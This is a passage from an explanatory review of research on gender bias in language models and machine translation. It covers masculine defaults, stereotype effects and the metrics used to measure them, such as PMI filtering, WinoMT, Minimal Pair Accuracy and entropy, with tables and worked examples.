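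McMilin also made a simpler set with only one person in each sentence, such as "The female engineer said that ___ would need more time to complete the project". Other versions used "male" or no gender word. The table gives the balanced accuracy on both sets, which is the average of the share of open sentences that the method detects and the share of settled sentences that it correctly passes. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

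| Model | Winogender | Simpler sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69% | 56% |
| BERT-large | 74% | 66% |
| RoBERTa-base | 77% | 57% |
| RoBERTa-large | 84% | 57% |
| BART-base | 63% | 50% |
| BART-large | 70% | 66% |
| UL2 | 67% | 45% |
| Flan-UL2 (UL2 after instruction tuning) | 71% | 61% |
| GPT-3 | 60% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5, RLHF | 73% | 91% |

RoBERTa-large did well on the harder sentences but barely beat guessing on the simpler ones. In 61 per cent of the simpler sentences that stated the worker's gender, the date still moved the probability by more than half a percentage point. McMilin's equations predict a weak date effect even in these sentences, and McMilin chose this low threshold for convenience. A better threshold might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy.

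The method can also fail when a model is already close to certain. The RLHF version of GPT-3.5 showed a shift of 0.0 points for "The doctor told the man that ___ would be on vacation next week", although nothing in the sentence gives the doctor's gender. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one pronoun, a date has little effect. This might help explain why accuracy on Winogender fell from 85 to 73 per cent between the two versions of GPT-3.5, which McMilin could not clearly explain. The same problem could make the method miss the cases that matter most, in which a model is confident about a gender that the text never gives.

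### Filtering out words that lean towards one gender

Dates and places are only two of the many neutral features that might affect a pronoun. Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Are Models Biased on Text Without Gender-Related Language?*, took a broader approach and removed every sentence containing a word that leaned strongly towards either gender. Their framework, UnStereoEval, starts from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and counts how often each word appears in the same ten-word window as "he" or "she". The score for a word w is the difference between two PMI values:

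δ(w) = PMI(w, "she") − PMI(w, "he")

A positive score means that the word leans towards "she", and a negative score that it leans towards "he". As an illustration with invented counts, take a corpus of 10 million windows, of which 600,000 contain "he", 300,000 contain "she" and 1,000 contain "vacations". The word "vacations" shares 60 windows with "he" and 45 with "she". Using natural logarithms,

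- PMI("vacations", "she") = ln[(45 × 10,000,000) ÷ (1,000 × 300,000)] = ln 1.5 = 0.41
- PMI("vacations", "he") = ln[(60 × 10,000,000) ÷ (1,000 × 600,000)] = ln 1 = 0
- δ("vacations") = 0.41 − 0 = 0.41

The word leans feminine on this score even though it appears more often with "he", because "he" is twice as common in the corpus as a whole.

The filter keeps a sentence only if none of its words scores above a chosen limit in either direction. Belem and colleagues applied it to Winogender and to WinoBias, a similar test built on occupations, with limits of 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5. The filter removed most of WinoBias (409 of 1,586 pairs remained at the limit of 0.65), so they also created new sentences. They picked 500 words with scores near zero and had ChatGPT write sentences of three lengths containing each word and either "he" or "she". They swapped the pronoun in each sentence to make a minimal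 pair. ChatGPT then flagged unnatural sentences for removal, and six people who checked samples judged, on average, 97 per cent of the sentences neutral.

The filter uses only the highest-scoring word in a sentence, so a sentence with three words that each score 0.4 would pass. If those words contributed independently, their scores would add up to 1.2, which corresponds to a factor of 3.3 in favour of "she". Sentences about people called John and Brad passed even the strictest limit, and only the ChatGPT check removed them. Belem and colleagues also left numbers and dates out of the vocabulary, so their filter couldn't have caught the link between 1953 and "he".

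### Few neutral results, and opposite preferences

Belem and colleagues counted a model as neutral on a pair if it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other. They tested 28 open models, including Llama-2, Mistral, OLMo and Pythia models. The models were neutral on 9 to 41 per cent of the filtered pairs for the shortest new sentences, and on 3 to 44 per cent for the Winogender sentences.

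Of the 28 models, 22 favoured "he" in "We appreciate that ___'s here". Most models favoured "she" in "___ plans adventurous vacations every year", according to AIhub's plain-language account of the study, *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024).

Larger models were not consistently more neutral, and neither were models trained on the Pile, even though the word scores came from that collection. GPT-J and one of the Pythia models were both trained on the Pile, but GPT-J had the highest score of any model on the short sentences, at 41 per cent, while the Pythia model scored only 12 per cent.

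The direction of the preference varied widely. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which a model favoured "she" minus the percentage on which it favoured "he", after filtering at 0.65.

| Model | Short new sentences (median 6 words) | Long new sentences (median 20 words) | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | −61 | −31 | −62 |
| Pythia 1.4B, trained without duplicate texts | +56 | +38 | −77 |
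| OPT 6.7B | −49 | −5 | −68 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −51 | −5 | −66 |
| Llama-2 70B | −27 | +5 | −69 |
| OLMo-7B | +46 | +44 | −72 |
| MPT 30B | +56 | +35 | −74 |

On WinoBias and Winogender, all 28 models favoured "he", by margins of 30 to 94 points. On the new sentences, some models leaned strongly towards "he" and others just as strongly towards "she". The two versions of Pythia 1.4B leaned in opposite directions, although they differed only in whether the developers had removed duplicate texts from the training data.

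### What a general default can explain

Belem and colleagues infer that these preferences may not be a simple effect of the training data, since the sentences contain no words that the data link strongly to either gender. Their score does not support that inference, because subtracting one PMI value from the other cancels the overall frequency of the pronouns. Rearranging the definition makes this visible:

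P("she" | w) ÷ P("he" | w) = e^δ(w) × P("she") ÷ P("he")

When δ is zero, the ratio on the left equals the ratio of the pronouns in the whole corpus. In the invented corpus, a neutral word appears twice as often with "he" as with "she". A model that reproduced those frequencies would give "he" twice the probability of "she". This exceeds the limit of 1.65, so the model would not be neutral on any of the sentences. The filter removes differences between words but not a general preference for "he", which can also come from the pronoun's frequency in the training data.

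The new sentences make a general preference especially important, because the pronoun is the first word in at least half of the short ones. All 28 models process text from left to right, so they assign a probability to "He" or "She" before any other word of the sentence. For such a pair, the logarithm of the ratio between the two versions is

ln[P("She") ÷ P("He")] + ln[P(rest | "She") ÷ P(rest | "He")]

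The left-hand term is the same for every sentence that begins with the pronoun. If the filter pushes the right-hand term towards zero, the model's preference at the start of a text determines the result.

This accounts for much of what Belem and colleagues found, including why a model can lean the same way across thousands of unrelated short sentences and why filtering at 0.65 changed the scores on those sentences by no more than 1.3 points. It also fits the weaker lean of several models on long sentences, which contain more words that can outweigh the starting preference. The two Pythia models could differ because the preference at the very start of a text depends on small chance differences in training. In WinoBias and Winogender, the pronoun usually comes in the middle of the sentence, and the consistent lean towards "he" there fits the greater frequency of "he" in running text.

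But a default doesn't explain every result. If "he" is more common overall, it is unclear why MPT 30B and OLMo-7B favour "She" at the start of a sentence. A default also can't explain why models reverse their preference between sentences with the same structure. Most of the 28 models favoured "she" in "___ hung up the telephone", and most favoured "he" in "___ monitors the overheads continuously". Each majority was at least 15 models, so at least two models must have switched. Because both sentences begin with the pronoun, each model's starting preference is the same in both, and only the later words can have caused the switch.

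Gendered words also seem to have had some influence on the Winogender results. Filtering at 0.65 raised the share of neutral results by 5 to 12 points in 18 of the 28 models. This evidence is weak because only 107 pairs remained, and a score of 30 per cent on that many pairs has a standard error of more than 4 points. All the models were also tested on the same 107 pairs, so the 18 gains aren't independent.

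A score that subtracted each model's general preference, as *EuroGEST* does for stereotypes, would separate that preference from the effect of the words. McMilin's date test separates them by changing only the date in a sentence, so it is better evidence than UnStereoEval that a neutral feature can influence a pronoun. UnStereoEval mainly shows how rarely these models treat the two pronouns as equally likely.

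### "Someone" and "person"

Newer studies have tested sentences that refer to a person without giving an occupation. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) tested calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match its rate of correct answers. If a well-calibrated model gives 80 per cent probability to each of a hundred answers, about 80 of them will be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by probability and averages the gap between each group's mean probability and its success rate.

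The sentences end with the pronoun, as in "The lawyer stated that the legal case was won by him". When Sabir and colleagues replaced the occupation with "someone" or "person", the error rose in most cases. Llama-3.1-8B's error was 0.111 with occupations, 0.134 with "someone" and 0.138 with "person". Gemma-2-9B's errors were much higher, at 0.327, 0.364 and 0.367. But GPT-J's error fell slightly with "person", from 0.076 to 0.063.

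Sabir and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched the pronoun that human annotators considered more stereotypical, whether or not the text supported it. By this standard, a model that confidently calls every nurse "she" is well calibrated. They conclude that naming an occupation reduces a model's uncertainty and so improves its calibration, but this is true only in that narrow sense. For "someone", neither pronoun is correct, so a higher error shows a mismatch with human stereotypes rather than a failure to interpret the sentence.

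On WinoBias sentences in which "person" replaced one of the two occupations, Gemma-2-9B's calibration error was 0.067 where annotators expected a masculine pronoun and 0.895 where they expected a feminine one. The model agreed with the annotators on only 51 per cent of sentences overall. A model that chose the masculine pronoun almost every time with high confidence would produce these results.

Even the word "person" can lean masculine in text written by people. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) examined a model's predictions for sentences from two collections of fiction. Most predictions for "person" and "people" were neutral, but the rest were masculine about twice as often as feminine. In the science fiction, sentences with masculine predictions tended to involve invention, technical work or groups engaged in physical action, which a fixed preference for "he" would not explain.

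### Rewriting longer texts

Most people who use a chatbot ask it to summarise or rewrite something rather than fill in a missing pronoun, and the model may add a gender when it does so. For *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) had 100 native English speakers write 640 short messages, emails and notes, averaging 66 words. Each text centres on a person identified by a name, an occupation, a title or a family term, and uses "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for that person.

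In April 2025, Kotek and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite the texts as journalism and to make them funnier. They counted misgendering errors, which change a gender given in the original, and gendering errors, which add a gender where the original gave none. The models misgendered the person in fewer than 5 per cent of cases when the original used "he" or "she", but often added a gender when it used "they" or no pronoun.

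For nouns with a strong gender stereotype, the models added the stereotypical gender. One text mentioned a social worker without any pronoun, and Gemini's rewrite referred to "her presence" and "the nice lady". For nouns without a clear stereotype, such as "healthcare worker", the models added "he" more often than "she". GPT-4o also changed "salesperson" to "salesman". The models sometimes avoided gender, as in a rewrite that described a "local resident" who had announced "their engagement".

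Gendering was more frequent with titles and family terms than with names and occupations. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, since "Mrs." already suggests a woman to most readers and a rewrite that adds "she" involves little guessing. Adding "she" is a clearer error when the original calls Mrs. Thompson "they", as one of the texts does. The best evidence of a masculine default therefore comes from the ambiguous nouns.

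Kotek and colleagues suspect that developers have reduced bias for occupations, which most existing tests use, without solving the wider problem. The low error rate with explicit pronouns and the lower rate of gendering for occupations are consistent with this, but a study of two finished models can't show what their developers did. OpenAI and Google have released much stronger models since April 2025, and these results don't show how they behave.

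### German nouns as a contrast

German is a useful comparison because its nouns often mark gender where English nouns don't. In *GRUFF*, Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam (2026) gave seven models sentences such as "Die Tierärztin sagte, dass ___ an Wochenenden nicht arbeitet" (the vet said that ___ doesn't work at weekends). The article and the noun's ending both mark the vet as a woman, so the pronoun should be "sie".

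The models chose the matching pronoun, "er" or "sie", almost every time for masculine and feminine nouns, even when no earlier sentence had used it. They almost never chose "xier" or "en", two newer gender-neutral pronouns, for nouns in gender-neutral forms unless an earlier sentence had introduced the pronoun. The results for "er" and "sie" support McMilin's distinction between specified and unspecified tasks, since a model given a clear gender cue has little need to rely on a default.

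Models don't always follow a cue, however. Mewes and colleagues added up to five sentences about a second person with a different pronoun, and accuracy fell sharply. Averaged over texts with and without these added sentences, accuracy was 67 per cent for "er" and 63 per cent for "sie", a difference that was not statistically significant. In most errors, the models repeated the second person's pronoun. Stereotypes about occupations had little consistent influence, and some errors contradicted them. For example, the models were prone to use masculine pronouns for hairdressers and feminine ones for stockbrokers.

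### How the default changes during training

McMilin found that later training stages matter, and *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) reports a similar finding in more detail. It studies OLMo 3, whose developers published the training data and a copy of the model after each stage of training. The model wrote 9,600 short stories about workers, given only an occupation and a level of education. Another model then determined the gender of each main character. On stories where the prompt had stated the gender, its answer matched the prompt in 90.5 per cent of cases.

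Each stage made the model more likely to write about a woman. The odds were 2.31 times the original model's after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. If the original model had written about women half the time, an odds ratio of 3.14 would raise the share to 76 per cent. Except in the most male-dominated occupations, the model wrote about women more often than their share of the American workforce would suggest.

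Some of the initial increase may come from the prompts. The original model could only continue a text, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it the opening of a story, but they instructed the later versions to write one. All three later versions received the same instruction, so the rise from 2.31 to 3.14 must have another cause. Because the prompts also named an occupation, the study measures a mixture of stereotypes and defaults. It still shows that the later stages can move a model towards women across many occupations while leaving the differences between occupations in place.

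*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) reports a similar shift in translation, where masculine forms fell from about 85 to about 75 per cent after instruction tuning. The masculine default weakened but remained, whereas OLMo 3 overrepresented women relative to their real share in most of the occupations tested.

The fine-tuning data don't readily explain the change in OLMo 3. Gadhia and colleagues found only 7.7 per cent more feminine than masculine words in the data, which they consider too little to account for the effect. Most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men than with women, so a model that copied those proportions would have moved in the opposite direction.

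## Pronoun and gender choice in machine translation

Anyone who reads both languages can compare a translation with its source text and see whether the source gave a person a gender or the system added one. This check isn't possible when a model writes a story about an engineer and makes the engineer a man, because there is no source text.

### Into "he" or "she", and into "il" or "la"

A system that outputs only one translation has to choose which English pronouns to use when the source language has no gendered pronouns. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* includes the Turkish sentence "Babası vasiyetinde evi ona bıraktı", in which a father leaves someone a house in his will. "Baba" means "father", so "his will" is certain. But the ending "-sı" and the pronoun "ona" refer to the father's child, and neither indicates gender. "Her father left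 her the house", "His father left him the house" and "Their father left them the house" are therefore all correct.

The English alone doesn't show whether the system added a gender. In "He asked his sister if she would visit," the word "sister" is correct if the Turkish has "kız kardeş" (sister). If the Turkish has only "kardeş" (sibling), the system added the sibling's gender. In both cases, the system guessed "he."

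In the other direction, an English noun without gender has to become masculine or feminine. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, give two Italian translations that ChatGPT produced on 26 July 2026. In one English sentence, a cook makes soup for "the housekeeper because he helped clean the room". The other sentence has "she" instead of "he". ChatGPT used the feminine "la governante" both times. In the version with "he" it also left out the pronoun, as Italian grammar allows, so a reader of the Italian can't tell that the housekeeper is a man.

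This example is difficult because "il governante" ordinarily means a ruler. A good translator might choose a different noun, such as "il domestico", but "la governante" is still wrong for a man.

The Turkish sentence is an unspecified task as far as the child is concerned, whereas the housekeeper sentence contains a gender cue.

### WinoMT and its accuracy score

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) introduced WinoMT, the test on which most of the later studies build. It combines Winogender and WinoBias into a set of 3,888 English sentences. Each sentence mentions a worker, and a pronoun reveals the worker's gender in all but 240 sentences, where the pronoun is neutral. The set has nearly equal numbers of men and women, and of workers who match and contradict the gender stereotype for their occupation. The stereotypes are based on American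 labour statistics.

The system being scored translates the sentences into a language with grammatical gender. One program then finds the word that corresponds to the worker, and another identifies that word's gender from its form or its article. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which this gender matches the worker's gender in the English. Native speakers who checked samples agreed with the automatic result 87 per cent of the time and with each other 90 per cent of the time.

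In 2019, Google Translate scored 53.1 per cent for Spanish, 63.6 per cent for French and 37.7 per cent for Russian. The best result across the six systems and eight languages was Microsoft Translator's 74.1 per cent for German. All the systems did better when the worker's gender fitted the stereotype. These systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the test.

Two quite different systems could each score about 50 per cent without using the pronoun at all. One that always chose the masculine would be right only when the pronoun was "he", while one that always followed the stereotype would get the gender of every female nurse right and every male nurse wrong.

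Stanovsky and colleagues partly dealt with this by also reporting the gap between men and women and the gap between stereotypical and unstereotypical workers. A large first gap points to a masculine default, and a large second gap points to stereotyping. But both gaps are averages over many sentences, so they don't show whether a system would have changed its translation of a particular sentence if the pronoun had been different.

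### Minimal Pair Accuracy and Prior Bias

Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, proposed a stricter score called Minimal Pair Accuracy (MPA). They arranged WinoMT sentences in pairs that differ only in the pronoun. MPA is the share of pairs in which the system gets both translations right. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* then added a third version of each sentence, with "they" in place of "he" or "she". Prior Bias measures how the translations of these neutral sentences divide between masculine and feminine forms, excluding any in which the software finds no gender.

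Here is an invented calculation with four occupations.

| Occupation | With "he" | With "she" | With "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | masculine | feminine | no gender found |
| Housekeeper | feminine | feminine | feminine |
| Mechanic | masculine | masculine | masculine |
| Farmer | masculine | masculine | masculine |

The system gets five of the eight sentences with "he" or "she" right, so its accuracy is 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5 per cent. It gets both sentences right only for the librarian, so its MPA is 1 ÷ 4 = 25 per cent. Two of the three neutral sentences with a detectable gender are masculine, so its masculine prior is 2 ÷ 3 = 67 per cent.

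The three scores together can distinguish behaviours that accuracy alone cannot distinguish. The next table gives the scores that four hypothetical translators would get on a large set in which half the occupations are mostly male and half mostly female.

| Translator | Accuracy | MPA | Masculine prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the masculine | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Always follows the stereotype | 50% | 0% | 50% |
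| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Follows every pronoun, otherwise uses the masculine | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A low MPA shows that a system often fails to use the cue, and a high masculine prior shows that it defaults to masculine forms. To detect stereotyping, researchers must also compare mostly male occupations with mostly female ones, because a masculine prior of 50 per cent could come from a stereotype or from chance.

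MPA can't show why a system failed to use a cue. In the housekeeper sentence, the reader has to work out that "he" refers to the housekeeper, not the cook. A system that linked "he" to the cook would make the same mistake as one that ignored the pronoun.

### Scores from older systems to translation-tuned models

The 2025 study tested three systems built for translation, and *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* compared them with three versions of a general language model. Llama 2 is the base model, TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on text that includes translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase instruction-tuned on translation tasks. All the scores are for translation from English into Italian. The 2025 study has no Prior Bias figures because it came before that measure.

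| Model | Accuracy | MPA | Resolved pairs with a mostly female occupation | Masculine prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 42.6% | 6.1% | 82.3% | – |
| NLLB-200 | 57.0% | 30.2% | 69.1% | – |
| mBART | 60.9% | 38.5% | 61.9% | – |
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 13.1% | 73.4% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 12.3% | 77.4% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% | 50.4% | 75.2% |

OPUS-MT, Llama 2 and TowerBase scored far below the 25 per cent that random guessing would achieve on MPA. This is partly because the software found no gender in 9 to 13 per cent of the language models' translations and counted these as errors, but there were too few of them to explain such low scores. These models mostly gave the same gender whichever pronoun was in the source text.

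When a model followed the pronoun, the occupation was usually one held mostly by women. All three older systems translated "librarian" correctly with both "he" and "she", but none produced the feminine "la meccanica" for a mechanic referred to as "she". If stereotypes were the only cause, they would be equally hard to override for both kinds of occupation. The difference suggests that the models also default to masculine forms, which makes male librarians easier to translate correctly and female mechanics harder.

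Instruction tuning increased correct pairs with mostly male occupations from 3.5 per cent of all pairs for Llama 2 to 18.2 per cent for TowerInstruct, and those with mostly female occupations from 9.6 to 18.5 per cent. These figures are MPA multiplied by the share in the fourth column. Accuracy for women rose from 23.3 to 52.0 per cent, but accuracy for men fell from 80.8 to 72.9 per cent. Some of the improvement for women may therefore come from a weaker masculine default rather than better use of the pronoun.

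In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, Manna and colleagues added three target languages and a second family of models, built on Google's open model Gemma 2. GemmaX2 and TowerPlus are versions of Gemma 2 tuned for translation. Each cell gives MPA, then the masculine prior.

| Model | Italian | Spanish | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12.9% / 85.8% | 16.4% / 85.6% | 15.5% / 81.4% | 20.4% / 87.3% |
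| TowerInstruct | 33.3% / 76.3% | 43.6% / 77.7% | 37.9% / 73.3% | 46.5% / 77.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 10.2% / 85.7% | 20.4% / 87.4% | 10.4% / 83.7% | 23.9% / 86.1% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% / 78.1% | 72.2% / 73.4% | 55.8% / 73.0% | 68.1% / 69.1% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% / 89.1% | 87.0% / 92.8% | 70.5% / 90.6% | 79.9% / 89.4% |

Tuning for translation raised MPA in every case, but its effect on the masculine default varied. TowerInstruct and GemmaX2 used the masculine less often than their base models when the English had "they". TowerPlus used the masculine more often than Gemma 2 in all four languages, although it also had by far the best MPA. The earlier finding that instruction tuning weakens the masculine default therefore doesn't hold for translation models in general.

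These are all small open models, with seven or nine billion parameters. The ChatGPT translation of "housekeeper" shows that a much more widely used system could still make this kind of error in July 2026, but a single pair is not enough to estimate how often it does.

### How a good reader of pronouns can keep a strong default

TowerPlus's two results are compatible because MPA uses sentences with "he" or "she", while Prior Bias uses sentences with "they". An Italian translator who follows every gendered pronoun and uses the traditional masculine whenever gender is unknown would score 100 per cent on both.

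A model can learn to follow pronouns while keeping its default preference for masculine forms. Suppose that without any cue it favours the masculine form of an occupation by 9 to 1. If "she" makes the feminine form three times as likely relative to the masculine, the model still favours the masculine by 9 to 3. If "she" makes it a hundred times as likely, the model favours the feminine by 100 to 9. Training can strengthen the pronoun's effect in this way without changing the original 9 to 1 odds. Manna and colleagues found some support for this account when they switched off a few internal components that respond to the pronoun. This turned many feminine forms masculine but left most masculine forms unchanged.

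TowerPlus's default is also much stronger than any stereotype it follows. In Spanish, only 7.2 per cent of its translations of sentences with "they" were feminine. About half of the occupations in the test are mostly female, so even if every feminine translation were for one of those occupations, only about 14 per cent of their translations would be feminine.

Whether a 90 per cent prior for the masculine is a fault depends on whether one accepts the masculine as a general form. Each translation follows a long-standing convention of Italian, Spanish, French and German. But across many such translations, about nine workers would be grammatically masculine for each feminine one, although the English sentences don't specify gender. Better use of pronouns doesn't change this, because they contain no "he" or "she".

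### Translating out of languages without gender

Zahraei and Emami measured how often systems chose each pronoun when translating six genderless languages into English. Each test passage names a man and a woman and uses a neutral pronoun for one of them. The Turkish "Sally ve Adam rakip. O daha hızlı koşuyor" means that Sally and Adam are rivals and one of them runs faster. GPT-4, Google Translate and two other systems translated the second sentence as "He runs faster".

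In the sentences where a stereotype might affect the choice of pronoun, Google Translate used "he" 75 per cent of the time, "she" 19 per cent and "they" less than 1 per cent. The 2023 version of GPT-4 used "he" 60 per cent of the time, "she" 22 per cent and "they" 13 per cent. Both systems could often have avoided choosing a gender by using singular "they".

Dividing these sentences by topic helps separate the default from the stereotypes. The table shows how many times each system chose "he" for every time it chose "she".

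| Topic | Google Translate | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Traditionally masculine traits | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Professional success | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Physical ability | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Traditionally feminine traits | 2.8 | 1.5 |

Both systems preferred "he" even for feminine traits, which shows that they defaulted to "he". A default alone would have produced about the same ratio for every topic, so the differences between topics show that stereotypes also had an effect.

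Google Translate also tended to default to "he" in sentences that contained a clue to the right pronoun. The correct answers were split almost evenly between "he" and "she", but Google Translate chose "he" 85 per cent of the time and was right only 55 per cent of the time. Some errors had a different cause. In one Indonesian sentence, an uncle is an astronaut, an aunt is a chef, and one of them often prepares food in zero gravity. GPT-4 chose "she", apparently because preparing food suggested the chef, even though zero gravity pointed more strongly to the astronaut.

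The sentences are short and artificial, and GPT-4 itself wrote the first drafts of most of them in English. Each one mentions both a man and a woman, so they don't show how a system translates a neutral pronoun when a sentence mentions only one person.

Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, studied Basque, in which pronouns and most occupation words have no gender. When they translated WinoMT into Basque, sentences that differed only in "he" and "she" became identical. After removing the duplicates, they had a range of systems translate the remaining 1,827 sentences into Spanish and French. The Basque sentences don't indicate which gender is correct, so they compared the genders in the translations with employment statistics from the Basque Country.

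They made this comparison in two ways. The first, a correlation, shows whether a system uses feminine forms more often for occupations with more women. It can be perfect even when the system nearly always uses the masculine. If women make up 20, 50 and 80 per cent of three occupations and a system uses the feminine 2, 5 and 8 per cent of the time, the correlation is 1. The second measure, GRAPE, compares the rates themselves. It is 0 when a system uses feminine forms as often as the statistics suggest, 1 when it uses them twice as often, and −1 when it never uses them. In the invented example, the system uses the feminine a tenth as often as the statistics suggest, so the score for each occupation is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9.

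The systems' choices matched the employment statistics moderately well but consistently leaned toward masculine forms. The systems included OpenAI's GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, so the masculine default in translation is not limited to small or old models.

Translating into Basque usually requires no choice of gender. Murillo and colleagues wrote masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences and compared the quality of their Basque translations. Some systems did slightly better on the masculine versions, so the gender in the source sentence can affect translation quality even when the target language doesn't mark it.

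### Confidence when gender is open

The studies above mostly examine the single translation a system outputs, which can be the same whether the system gives the masculine form a probability of 51 per cent or 99 per cent. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, therefore drew 128 random translations of each sentence and measured how much they varied. They argued that an unbiased model should be confident when a pronoun settles the gender and uncertain when it doesn't.

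One of their sentences is about a mechanic who called to say that "he", "she" or "they" had completed a repair. With "he" and with "they", the Spanish version of OPUS-MT used only the masculine "el mecánico". With "she", it used the feminine in 43 of the 128 translations. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, makes the problem clear. For two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

−p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

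With "she", p is 43 ÷ 128 = 0.34 and the entropy is 0.64, close to the maximum of 0.69, so the model was highly uncertain even though the English specified the gender. With "they", which does not specify a gender, the entropy is 0, meaning the model was completely certain.

For their main results, Staliūnaitė and colleagues used a broader kind of entropy that depends on how similar the sampled translations are in meaning. It can detect gender in words other than the noun. In Russian, for instance, OPUS-MT sometimes combined a masculine noun for "courier" with a feminine verb, which a measure of the noun alone would miss. They then compared sentences with and without a cue using

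ΔH = (H with a cue − H without a cue) ÷ the average of the two

A negative ΔH is desirable because it means the model is less certain when the text gives no gender cue. For OPUS-MT in Spanish, H was 1.23 with a cue and 1.12 without one, so ΔH was 0.11 ÷ 1.175 = 0.09. ΔH was also positive for the other models in Spanish and French. It was negative for most models in Ukrainian and Russian, even though their translations were less accurate overall, so greater accuracy did not come with more appropriate uncertainty.

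This measure also picks up differences that have nothing to do with gender. In Ukrainian, the entropy for the mechanic with "they" was 2.38, although OPUS-MT used only masculine nouns, so most of that figure probably comes from other variations in wording. The standard is also open to dispute, because someone who accepts the masculine as the general form would see no reason for a model to be uncertain over "they". They would still count uncertainty over "she" as a fault.

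### What template sentences miss

WinoMT's fixed sentence patterns let researchers change a pronoun and keep everything else the same, but they also limit what the test can measure. Stanovsky and colleagues warned that artificial sentences might introduce biases of their own and that developers could easily tune a system to a test of this size. Some target words don't allow a fair test, such as the Spanish "sastre" (tailor), which has no feminine form. The patterns always involve an occupation, so the test doesn't cover "I", "you" or a person's name. It also doesn't measure how often a translator encounters a sentence with a difficult cue.

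*ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) tested more natural text. A trained linguist marked each word that referred to a person in a collection of English sentences as masculine, feminine or ambiguous. The linguist then marked every word that showed gender in the Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART. More than half of the English marks (909 of 1,559) were "ambiguous".

| English → Italian | TowerInstruct | mBART |
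|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous → masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous → feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Feminine → feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Feminine → masculine | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine → masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Masculine → feminine | 0 | 2 |

When they gave a gender to a person whose gender was ambiguous, TowerInstruct used the masculine in 86 per cent of cases and mBART in 88 per cent. A system could also use both genders for the same person. When translating "you're still dry, you're just being nice", TowerInstruct used the feminine "asciutta" for "dry" and the masculine "bravo" for "nice".

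Rescigno and colleagues also report recall, the share of feminine marks in the English that reappear as feminine in the Italian. TowerInstruct's recall was only 35 per cent, largely because its translations often contained no gendered word to compare. Italian leaves out many pronouns, and some of its adjectives have the same form for both genders. When the translation did show gender, it was feminine for 104 of 112 women, or 93 per cent.

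On WinoMT, TowerInstruct's accuracy for women was 52 per cent. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the *ConGA* one, because WinoMT counts a translation without a detectable gender as an error and *ConGA* excludes it. But the gap suggests that ordinary text often has clearer cues than WinoMT's sentences, where the reader has to work out which of two people a pronoun refers to. The masculine share for people of unknown gender was higher in the natural text, at 86 per cent, than in WinoMT's neutral sentences, at about 75 per cent. For this model, template sentences probably exaggerate how often it ignores a gender cue and understate how often it makes people masculine when there is no cue.

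## Which words and which parts of a model decide the gender

Accuracy scores measure how often a translation gets a person's gender wrong, but they don't identify which word in the source led to the choice. Researchers can investigate this by changing a single word and translating the sentence again. They can also examine the model's internal activity, though outsiders can do this only if the developers have published the model.

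### Adding an adjective

In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues added "pretty" before every woman's occupation in the WinoMT sentences and "handsome" before every man's. Google Translate's accuracy rose by 10.4 percentage points in Spanish, 11.2 in Russian and 4.5 in Ukrainian. In one sentence, a janitor dislikes a baker because "she" messes up the kitchen. Google Translate made the baker a man, "el panadero", although it correctly translated "she" as "ella" later in the sentence. When "pretty" was added before "baker", the translation became "la panadera bonita", even though the adjective only hints at the baker's gender and the pronoun had already settled it.

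Stanovsky and colleagues always matched the adjective to the person's gender, so their experiment couldn't show whether a mismatched adjective makes translations less accurate. Renduchintala and Williams (2022), in *Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender*, tested both matching and mismatched adjectives. They generated English sentences such as "My nurse is a good father", in which another word shows the worker's gender, and had open models translate them into 20 languages. Accuracy was highest for Portuguese, at only 74 per cent. They also added stereotyped adjectives, either to the occupation ("that handsome nurse is my brother") or to the gender cue ("that nurse is my handsome brother").

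The adjective affected accuracy, although it should make no difference because "brother" already answers the question. For women, accuracy was highest with "sexy", "feminine", "graceful", "delicate" and "affectionate", and lowest with "logical". For men in stereotypically female occupations, it was highest with "logical" and lowest with "feminine". This pattern did not appear for men in stereotypically male occupations, for whom accuracy was highest with "emotional" and "delicate". The results were similar wherever the adjective was placed.

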